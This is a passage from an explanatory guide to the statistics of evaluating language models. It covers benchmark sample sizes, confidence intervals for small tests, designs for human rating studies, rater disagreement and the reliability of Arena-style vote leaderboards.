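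Miller's example gives 969 items for a 3-point gap, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. He assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that their correlation is 0.5. These assumptions make ω² equal to 1/12, but he mistakenly uses 1/9. With the correct value, the answer is 727 items. However, his example also assumes no answer luck, so 1,000 items is still on the low side for a test that scores one answer per item as good or bad.

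The same mistake affects a second example, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats. For a 198-item test, the example gives a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 with ten. The corrected figures are about 12.9 and 6.8, so repeated answers help slightly more than the example suggests.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in language models, each measured as the difference between two rates on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs. The average bias was 3.4 percentage points, and the average 95% interval was 5.7 points wide, which corresponds to a minimum detectable effect of about 4 points. The interval excluded zero for 35 of the 52 biases.

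Researchers knew about the problem before chatbots became popular. Card and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that experiments with too little statistical power were common in language processing. Many test sets in GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, were too small to confirm the improvements researchers were reporting on them.

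They also warned that when a small study does find a significant improvement, it will probably exaggerate the true effect or even get its direction wrong. In the example with 100 separate items per version, the true gap is 6 points, but an observed gap has to exceed about 10.4 points to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the improvement by more than 70%. A developer who runs many small tests and keeps only the significant results will end up with a record that overstates its progress.

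### Why small benchmarks need other intervals

The calculations so far rely on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent values follows a bell-shaped normal curve, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Specialised benchmarks often have few values. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

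Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual methods on simulated data, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then computed several kinds of interval for every test and checked whether each contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often with fewer items. They call this "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for a shortfall of 2.5 points, but the larger shortfalls at smaller sizes are a real concern.

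The trouble is that the usual formula computes the standard error from the observed share. When the observed share happens to fall near 0 or 1, the estimated error collapses. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error comes from the candidate rate itself. With z = 1.96, it works out as

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

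If a model gives ten good answers out of ten, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. For 80 good answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 71.1% to 86.7%, close to the usual 72.2% to 87.8%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which treats all true rates as equally likely before updating on the data. For ten correct answers out of ten, the Bayesian interval runs from 71.5% to 99.8%. For paired comparisons and grouped items they recommend only Bayesian methods, because every other method they tried, including clustered standard errors, had poor coverage in small samples. They don't name a sample size at which the usual formula becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are about as easy to compute and no worse in large samples, so a developer might as well always use them.

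Many analysts would instead use the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed items, with repeats allowed, recomputes the average each time and reports the range of the middle 95% of those averages. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) names it as a common way to compute intervals. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages over many items. It is also inaccurate in small samples, since resampling ten good answers always gives ten good answers.

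Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger set of simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software library. (The part of the work on LLM judges belongs to a later section.) Arawjo tested intervals on artificial data and on small random samples from real benchmark results. For a single share, the 95% intervals had the following coverage:

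| Data and method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, usual formula | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Artificial, bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Artificial, Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Real benchmarks, usual formula | 84.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Real benchmarks, bootstrap | 85.5% | 90.9% | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Real benchmarks, Wilson | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

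Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, but on the real benchmarks the bootstrap was nearly adequate with 50 items and fully adequate with 100. The artificial data are a harder test because seven of the twelve success rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. They are still relevant here because behaviour tests often look for faults that occur in only a few per cent of replies.

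When two models are scored 0 or 1 on the same items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds two imaginary items, one won by each model, and then applies the usual paired formula. For the two chatbot versions, this widens the interval from [−1.2, +13.2] points to [−1.7, +13.5]. On artificial data with 15 items, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true gap 99.2% of the time and the bootstrap interval 62.9%. With 100 items, the figures were 96.7% and 88.6%. The library reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

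### Where the two papers disagree

The two sets of simulations agree on Wilson intervals and the bootstrap, but not on paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend their Bayesian method, while Arawjo finds Bonett–Price more reliable. In the worst of Arawjo's artificial scenarios, Bonett–Price covered the true gap 91.7% of the time, against 89.0% for the Bayesian method. It also produced fewer false positives (1.2% against 2.3%) and ran much faster. However, it had lower power, detecting real differences in 20.4% of cases against 24.4% for the Bayesian method.

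Bowyer and colleagues didn't test Bonett–Price, so their finding that non-Bayesian methods fail on small paired samples doesn't apply to it. They say that their methods do no worse than the usual ones on large samples, but Arawjo reports that the paired Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This is probably because the method generates 10,000 candidate estimates without using the data, then weights them by how well they fit it. As the amount of data grows, fewer candidates fit well.

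On tests with fewer than 100 items, avoiding the usual formula and the bootstrap matters much more than choosing between the two methods. Bonett–Price is the safer default because a developer can keep using it as the test grows.

### Eight prompts and twenty items

Arawjo shows why this matters in practice with the example of a student choosing among eight prompts that ask a small language model to sort messages into categories. The student has labelled 20 messages. To simulate this choice with real data, Arawjo ran all eight prompts on 120 customer-support tickets, treated the results on all 120 as the truth, and drew random sets of 20 to see what the student would conclude.

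A student who picked the tallest bar in a chart would choose a sub-optimal prompt 43% of the time. Checking whether error bars of one standard error overlap would hardly help, because they overlapped in all but 0.1% of draws. Bootstrap intervals for the differences between prompts would instead make the student overconfident. The simplest kind contained the true difference 88% of the time, and a more refined kind only 82%.

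Bonett–Price intervals, widened to allow for the 28 pairs of prompts, were almost never wrong, but with 20 items they were nearly useless for choosing a prompt, because they ruled out even the worst one in only 3% of draws. With 80 items they ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of draws, along with about two of the seven others, and in 1,500 draws they never ruled out the best. Eighty items were therefore enough to discard bad prompts but not to identify the best one.

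The results for 80 items probably somewhat understate the variation a student would see with 80 fresh tickets. Arawjo drew the samples from a pool of only 120 tickets, so unless tickets could repeat within a draw, each sample contained two thirds of the data used as the truth. Qiu found the same effect in the maths benchmark, where drawing a large part of a small pool made scores look more stable than the textbook formula predicts.

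### What NIST's statistical models add

The formulas so far treat each language model, or each pair of models, separately. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, proposes analysing many language models together with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the item's difficulty, and the difficulties are treated as random draws from a population. Each item's difficulty is estimated using the answers of every language model that attempted it.

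Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy (accuracy on all similar items) to plain averaging, but with narrower intervals. The gain depends on extra assumptions about the data, which the analyst can partly check. According to the NIST report, the simple standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for accuracy on the fixed benchmark.

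The estimated difficulties can also expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned. Either people and language models struggle with different questions, or the labels are poor.

The most useful output for planning a test is the split between variation across items and inconsistency on the same item, which are the two parts of Miller's variance. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other on whether an argument is logically valid. Their success varied more from item to item on the table problems, where they were fairly consistent on each item, than on the logic problems, where they were less consistent. A developer who wants a more precise score should therefore write more table problems, but could gain more on the logic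 task by having the models answer the existing items several times.

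## How many items and how many raters human annotation needs

Human ratings contain a source of chance that marking by a program does not, because two people often mark the same answer differently. This is a third source, in addition to the differences between items and the random variation in the model's answers. A developer who can pay for 1,000 ratings has to choose between one rating on each of 1,000 items and several ratings on each of fewer items.

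### What a second opinion is worth

Raters differ in strictness, taste and attention. Call the variances due to items, to the model's answers and to raters σ_I², σ_A² and σ_R². If the model answers each of N items once and K people rate each answer, with new people for every item, the variance of the average rating is

Var = (σ_I² + σ_A²)/N + σ_R²/(NK)

Adding raters per item shrinks only the second term. The general rule is to divide each source of variance by the number of times the design samples it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same rule to automatic pipelines, where the sources of variance are items, prompt wordings and repeated runs.

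The value of a second rating depends on how much raters agree. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from the answers and not from the raters:

ρ = (σ_I² + σ_A²)/(σ_I² + σ_A² + σ_R²)

It is also the correlation to expect between two people's ratings of the same answer. At ρ = 1 everyone agrees and a second rating adds nothing. At ρ = 0 two ratings of one answer are no more alike than ratings of two different answers. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent ratings that would give the same precision, is

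n_eff = NK/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the design effect from the discussion of grouped items, with several raters of one answer in place of several questions about one passage. At a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 ratings are worth very different amounts:

| Design | Worth, in independent ratings | Standard error if 80% of ratings are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one rater each | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
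| 200 items, five raters each | 333 | 2.2 points |
| 50 items, twenty raters each | 95 | 4.1 points |

Even with unlimited raters, 50 items would give only as much precision as 100 independent ratings (N/ρ). To reach a standard error of 2 points, the developer needs 400 ratings with one rater per item, 800 with three and 1,200 with five. At the $0.083 a label quoted earlier, these would cost $33, $66 and $100.

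Experiments with professional translators support spreading ratings across more documents. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations and repeatedly drew small simulated studies from them. They measured how often a second study confirmed the order of every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. Rating n documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each. They caution that results could differ for other tasks or less expert raters.

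There are a few good reasons to buy second opinions anyway. One is that items can be expensive. If a new item costs c_item and a rating costs c_rating, the cheapest design has

K = √((c_item/c_rating) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

raters per item. At a correlation of 0.5, three raters are best when an item costs nine times as much as a rating. Model answers, however, are nearly free, so each of the three should usually rate a fresh answer to the same prompt. This spreads the answer luck as well. If items account for 30% of the variance, answer luck for 20% and raters for 50%, then 200 items with five raters are worth 333 ratings when everybody sees the same answer and 455 when each rater sees a different one.

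A developer also can't estimate ρ, or notice a careless rater by comparison with others, if each answer has only one rater. To solve this, several people can rate the same small set of answers in a pilot, and the main study can then use one rater per item.

### When the same few people rate everything

The formula assumes new raters for every item, but many studies hire three or four people and give them the whole test. A strict rater is then strict on all the items, and adding items does nothing to average this out. Let σ_S² be the variance in strictness between raters and σ_E² the rest of the rater variance, and let σ_I² now include answer luck. If the same K people rate all N items, the variance of the average is

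Var = σ_I²/N + σ_S²/K + σ_E²/(NK)

The middle term doesn't contain N. Suppose strictness makes up only 10% of the total variance, the answers 50% and everything else 40%. The same 1,000 ratings are then worth:

| Design | New raters for every item | The same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one rater each | 1,000 | 10 |
| 200 items, five raters each | 333 | 44 |
| 50 items, twenty raters each | 95 | 65 |

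With a fixed panel the order reverses, and the design with the most raters comes out best, though it is still poor. If 100 people each rated ten different items, with one rating per item, the ratings would be worth about 530. The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings per item, but published studies often omit these numbers. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* reviewed 117 comparisons from 41 papers and found that 34% didn't report the number of ratings per item and 28% didn't report the number of raters.

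Differences in strictness between raters matter less when each rater scores both models being compared, because a strict rater marks both down. Riley and colleagues found that giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings, compared with assigning translations to raters at random. But this doesn't remove a rater's preference for one model's style, which can decide the result.

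In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. A conventional paired test across sentences found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population of possible raters, no pair differed significantly.

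The three raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, while the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart. Leaving out one rater changed the winning model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku moved between first and last place. Some of the disagreement came from different preferences for length. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another showed no clear preference for more.

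Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that no number of sentences would make a three-person panel reliable here, and that 27 raters would reach the conventional threshold. The figure of 27 is too optimistic because it treats the whole observed spread between the models' averages as real. The raters' conflicting tastes alone would be expected to produce a larger spread. The usual estimate of the real variance between the models is therefore zero, in which case no panel could rank them. The conventional test is valid for checking whether these three people prefer one model, but that is rarely what an evaluation is meant to measure.

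### The evidence for more raters per item

In *Forest vs Tree* (2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology report that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough to tell two models apart, almost always with more than ten raters per item. This seems to contradict the first table.

Their study is a simulation based on five sets of labels in which several people had judged each item: toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (the DICES data, described below), offensive texts, and two questions about job-related tweets. They fitted a statistical distribution to each set and drew both the human ratings and the answers of an ideal model, A, from it. They drew model B's answers from a slightly distorted version. Since A was better by construction, a good design should have given a low p-value. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to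 500 raters per item.

They compared the models by four metrics. Accuracy checks whether a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation measures how far the spread of the model's answers lies from the spread of the raters' answers. KL divergence is another distance between the two spreads, and "wins" counts the items on which one model is closer to the raters than the other. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget, for the first two metrics:

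| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 raters per item |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 ratings, 1 rater | 500 ratings, 80 raters |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 ratings, 2 raters | 1,000 ratings, 140 raters |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 ratings, 1 rater | 250 ratings, 40 raters |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 raters | 250 ratings, 240 raters |

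One or two raters per item are best for accuracy, except on the question with twelve categories, probably because finding the most popular of twelve answers takes many votes. Dozens or hundreds of raters per item are best for total variation. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that developers should collect more items if they care about the majority vote and use more raters if they care about the range of human opinion.

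The reason is that errors in an average cancel and errors in a distance don't. Suppose that on every item 60% of people would call the answer safe. One model predicts exactly this share, and another predicts 70%. The developer asks K people about each item and measures how far each prediction lies from the observed share. The average distances are:

| Raters per item | Model that predicts 60% (correct) | Model that predicts 70% |
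|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 points | 23 points |
| 10 | 12 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 10 points |

With three raters per item, the observed share of "safe" ratings can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the perfect model looks badly wrong on most items and no better than its rival. Adding items doesn't help, because distances are never negative, so an overestimate on one item can't offset an underestimate on another. If the developer only wants the average share of "safe" ratings over all items, one rater per item estimates it without bias.

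The two tables serve different purposes. The flattery test measures how often people judge a reply good, which is an average, so it needs many items. A developer who trains a model to predict how much people will disagree about a reply needs many raters for each reply.

Pandita and colleagues' recommendation of many raters per item warrants some caution even for that purpose. At 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers about eight items, and the best design for total variation on the twelve-category question covers only one. So few items can be enough in a simulation where model B has the same kind of fault on every item. But real models differ in which items they get wrong, and eight conversations are too few to justify approving a chatbot. The preference for many raters also depends on using the p-value to choose the design. When Pandita and colleagues chose the design with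 the narrowest confidence interval instead, at the same budgets, ten or fewer raters per item were best for total variation on all five datasets. They acknowledge that they haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

The companion study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) by Homan, Korn and colleagues, simulates numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale. For many common metrics, 5 to 10 responses per item were not enough. With 1,000 items, the simulated models needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, to differ significantly in mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the raters' average. Like total variation, this metric is a distance, so it benefits from more raters for the same reason. The "wins" metric did better with more items because, as Homan and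 colleagues explain, it records only which model came closer, and small changes in either score seldom alter that.

One study needs 25,000 ratings and the other 1,000, partly because the 1,000 figure comes from the most favourable metric and a model B with a fairly large distortion of 0.3, while Homan and colleagues' main examples use 0.05 and 0.1. The scales aren't directly comparable, but a smaller distortion generally takes more ratings to detect.

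Both studies treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real raters along with all the items they had rated. In the toxicity data, each group of people had judged a batch of 20 comments. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The share of model B's answers that the researchers had corrupted mattered even more. On the DICES conversations, 5,000 ratings were enough when that share was 30%, but even 50,000 weren't enough when it was 20%.

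### Why 50 articles once seemed enough

*How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) concluded that 50 articles are enough to establish which of two models people prefer, which is surprisingly few compared with the budgets above. Professional proofreaders ranked news summaries by three models of the time, FlanT5, StableLM and GPT-4, for 100 articles from each of three collections. The researchers then drew 1,000 smaller samples from each set of 100 and reported that, with 50 articles, every sample favoured the same model as the full set.

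Much of this comes down to effect size. On one collection, GPT-4's summaries won 79% of comparisons against StableLM's. The power formula from the discussion of automatic benchmarks shows how quickly the requirement grows as a contest gets closer, with one comparison per article, 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate:

| True win rate | Articles needed |
|---|---|
| 79% | 21 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 54% | 1,220 |
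| 51% | 19,600 |

At the $3.25 per article that Shaib and colleagues paid each proofreader, the first row costs about $70 and the third about $4,000. The 54% is how often StableLM beat FlanT5 on the same collection. With 100 articles, its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 64%, so even the full set doesn't establish which model people prefer. Among 1,000 random samples of 50 articles, some should almost certainly have reversed such a narrow lead. The paper reports no reversals, so one of its figures is probably wrong.

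The samples also came from the same 100 articles and the same few proofreaders, so their agreement with the full set is little evidence that new articles or new proofreaders would give similar results. On one of the three collections, a single proofreader did all the ranking. The preferences also depended heavily on the question. StableLM beat GPT-4 in 21% of comparisons overall but in 76% when the proofreaders judged which summary best captured the main details of the event.

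Fifty articles are a sensible start for comparing a strong model with a weak one. Successive versions of a good chatbot are more likely to belong in the lower half of the table. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites an estimate that detecting a 1-point difference on a 100-point scale in machine translation takes 10,000 perfect human judgements. Typical studies are much smaller. In the review of 117 comparisons, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. Automatic scores can sometimes reduce the number of human ratings needed, as a later section explains.

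### Averaging a five-point scale

Many studies ask raters for a score from 1 to 5 or 1 to 6, then average the scores. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Strictly speaking, the scores are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) notes that researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether averaging such scores is legitimate.

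Average ratings can mislead. Suppose that for a certain user, answers rated 1, 3 and 5 are worth 0, 80 and 100. Model A gets a 5 on 60% of items and a 1 on the rest, and model B always gets a 3. A has the higher average rating, 3.4 against 3.0, but its answers are worth an average of 60 to this user, and B's are worth 80. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows in general how averaging can reverse a person's true preference, and that rescaling each rater's scores to a common mean and spread doesn't solve the problem when the steps between ratings are unequal in value. For a developer worried about rare but harmful replies, the simplest precaution is to report the share of 1s next to the average.

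An ordinal model replaces the average with a hidden quality scale, which thresholds divide into the visible scores. If a model's quality is m and the thresholds are τ₁, τ₂ and so on, the probability of score i is

P(score = i) = Φ(τ_i − m) − Φ(τ_{i−1} − m)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The data determine the thresholds, so the steps can have different widths. Further terms allow for strict raters and difficult items.

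Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, compared the statistical power of ordinal analysis with that of the conventional analysis, which treats ratings as interval data. They fitted ordinal models to six sets of human ratings, simulated studies with similar properties and analysed each study both ways. The ordinal analysis was more likely to detect a real difference in all conditions, and with 50 items it had about as much power as the conventional analysis with 100. The ordinal analysis helped most when differences were small and ratings were noisy. They conclude that most human evaluations in the field have too little power to detect the differences that typically occur.

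Using an ordinal model halved the number of items needed in Howcroft and Rieser's simulations, but the comparison favours that model because they generated the data from one. Real ratings may fit it less well. They also ran only 100 simulated studies per condition, so each power estimate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Ordinal analysis is still a reasonable default for rating scales, where the steps between ratings may be unequal. That problem doesn't arise with a yes/no question, such as whether a reply flatters the user.

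Howcroft and Rieser also recommend making the ratings themselves less noisy. In one of their datasets, researchers had the same texts rated again with more detailed instructions, and the raters agreed with each other more.

### Whether disagreement is error

Better instructions help if raters disagree because they misunderstand the task or lose concentration, but they should not remove sincere differences of opinion. Both kinds of disagreement enter the variance formula through the same term, σ_R², so the distinction does not affect the precision of an average, though it matters a great deal for what the average means.

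Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the *DICES Dataset* to study such differences. They recruited 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar matters, and one "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe" for the conversation. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, 104 ratings per conversation remained. Just over 60% of all ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

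A trust and safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five other experts had checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Chance in the choice of raters can explain very little of this difference, because with 104 raters the standard error of the share who call a conversation unsafe is at most 5 percentage points, and such errors would push the majority in both directions. Adding a thousand raters of the same kind would leave most of the gap.

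The right label depends on what the developer wants to measure. Experts are the better source on whether replies break the developer's safety policy, since they write the guidelines for raters. The crowd's majority vote is a precise estimate of a different quantity. If the developer wants to know what users would find unsafe, expert labels are biased, and a majority vote is also a poor summary because it counts a conversation as safe even when 45% of people consider it unsafe.

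Sincere disagreements are hard to identify from the ratings alone. Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Speed is decent evidence of carelessness, but an unusually tolerant rater could honestly label every conversation safe. The researchers acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and bad items needs more work.

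A retest can help separate lasting differences between raters from slips. The developer asks some raters to judge the same answers again after a few weeks and compares how well people agree with themselves and with each other. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5 and one person's two ratings at 0.8, differences between the answers account for 50% of the variance, lasting differences between people for 30% and slips for 20%. Training and clearer instructions can reduce the slips. The developer has to address the lasting differences by deciding whose opinions should count and recruiting accordingly.

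Even DICES has an unbalanced rater pool and some small groups. Of its 104 raters, 49 belonged to Generation Z, so an unweighted average gives young people more influence than they have in the adult population. Only 13 raters were multiracial, so the standard error for that group's view of a single conversation can be as high as 14 percentage points. Averaging over all 350 conversations makes the group's score steadier, but the score still reflects only those 13 people's views.

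## Votes and ratings from users at scale

In the simplest kind of user vote, a person enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has collected these votes since 2023. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 reports more than 3 million votes on over 400 models.

### One vote per comparison

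The sample sizes worked out earlier for news summaries also apply to votes. With the same 80% power and 5% false-positive rate, a developer needs about 190 votes to detect a true win rate of 60%, 780 to detect 55% and 4,900 to detect 52%.

Ties raise the number of votes needed. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of Arena votes and found that 30–40% were ties. Only decisive votes separate the models, so if 35% of votes are ties, getting 780 decisive votes takes 1,200 in total. Counting a tie as half a win for each side doesn't lower this total, because it reduces random variation but also pulls the win rate towards 50%, and the two effects cancel.

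A tie is also weak evidence that two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues predicted each vote from the models' ratings at that point, first using ratings that counted ties and then using ratings that ignored them. Ignoring ties improved the predictions by 0.5–3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though ties were still among the outcomes to predict. The gain is small (on one dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%), but it suggests that the ties carried little information about the models. Ties were hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings, but they were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts, so a developer who collects votes on easy prompts will waste many of them.

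The numbers above also hold only if each person votes once. If everyone casts ten votes, and two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the number of votes needed rises from 780 to about 1,480. One very active voter can have a similar effect. If one person casts 100 votes and 900 others cast one each, the group size in the design-effect formula is the number of votes per person, averaged over votes rather than people. That is about 11, so with the same correlation the 1,000 votes give only as much information as about 500 independent votes.

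### From votes to a leaderboard

A leaderboard compares dozens of models, and many pairs of them rarely meet. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single score r and assumes that the difference between two scores determines the win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(r_A − r_B)/400))

Software searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only differences between scores matter, so Arena fixes one model's score by convention and measures the others relative to it.

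The model can rank two systems that users have never compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, which puts it 70 points ahead. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, the model puts A 141 points ahead of C and predicts that A would win 69% of votes between them. This prediction can be wrong if, for example, C is unusually good at the kind of prompt on which A is weak.

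The 400 in the formula means that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Small leads correspond to win rates very close to 50%:

| Score gap | Win rate | Direct votes needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 100 |

Most votes on a leaderboard are indirect evidence about any given pair of models. After n votes against opponents of similar strength, with no ties, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n points. If two models are never compared directly, each needs about 19,000 votes against shared opponents before a 10-point gap between them is detectable. That is four times as many votes in total as a direct comparison would need.

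In July 2025, Arena switched from computing its confidence intervals with the bootstrap to using a formula based on the central limit theorem, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The formula gave nearly the same intervals with far less computation. Arena also began to give more weight to pairs of models that are rarely compared, so that frequently shown models don't dominate the result. This reweighting widened the intervals.

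*Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking software, includes a worked example based on a public dataset of about 140,000 votes. OpenAI's o3 scored 1,079.4, with a 95% interval from 1,072.9 to 1,085.9, and a version of GPT-4o scored 1,078.1. Confirming a gap that small would take about 600,000 votes comparing the two models directly.

### How many votes Arena requires

Under its April 2026 policy, Arena lists a public model once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. The May 2025 policy required 3,000 votes, or fewer if the interval was already narrow enough to separate the model from its neighbours. By the approximate formula above, 1,000 votes give an interval of about ±22 points and 3,000 give about ±12. Either number is enough to place a model in roughly the right part of the table, but not to show that it beats a model scoring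 10 points lower.

Arena now shows a "rank spread" next to each model's raw rank, giving the model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. Among the ten models in the Arena-Rank example, o3 has a raw rank of 4 and a rank spread from 2 to 9.

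The rank spread is cautious, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. In the same example, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is 18.5 points ahead of o3. Their intervals overlap, but if the two estimates are independent, the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, which would be significant in a study of just those two models. Some extra caution is reasonable, though, because readers can make hundreds of comparisons at once on a leaderboard.

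### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the top of a ranking. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recomputed all the scores. Recomputing the scores confirmed each change they report, but the method may miss others.

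| Votes | Deleted to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena, users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both of the deleted Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to a model ranked below 40th. Surprising results like these are influential because a vote's pull on a score is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. A loss to an equally rated model has a pull of 0.5, while a loss to a model expected to win 10% of the time has a pull of 0.9.

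Even so, deleting two such losses would raise the score of a model with 5,000 votes by only about 0.3 points, so the two leaders, both versions of GPT-4, must have been almost level already. The finding concerns the two most damaging votes in the whole dataset and a lead far too small to take seriously, which makes it less alarming than the percentage alone would be. It is still a good reason not to announce who is in first place without an interval. Intervals don't remove the problem entirely, though. In some arenas, Huang and colleagues could also delete a few votes and stop a model from being the sole leader in a ranking based on confidence intervals.

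They suggest that MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, is more robust because of its expert raters and prompts. The experts are probably not the main reason, since the MT-bench ranking is also fairly robust when an LLM judge votes instead. The questions may separate models better, or the six models in that dataset may have differed more in quality.

Min and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. Arena limits votes per internet address, and since September 2025 it has removed users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. It also discards conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its name, and thins out very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

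### Picking the best of many variants

Collecting more votes doesn't prevent a company from choosing which results to publish. Suppose it enters ten equally good variants of a model under anonymous labels, and each receives 1,000 votes. The scores will differ by chance, with a standard error of 11 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning variant will look about 17 points better than it is. With 27 variants, the average overestimate rises to about 2 standard errors, or 22 points.

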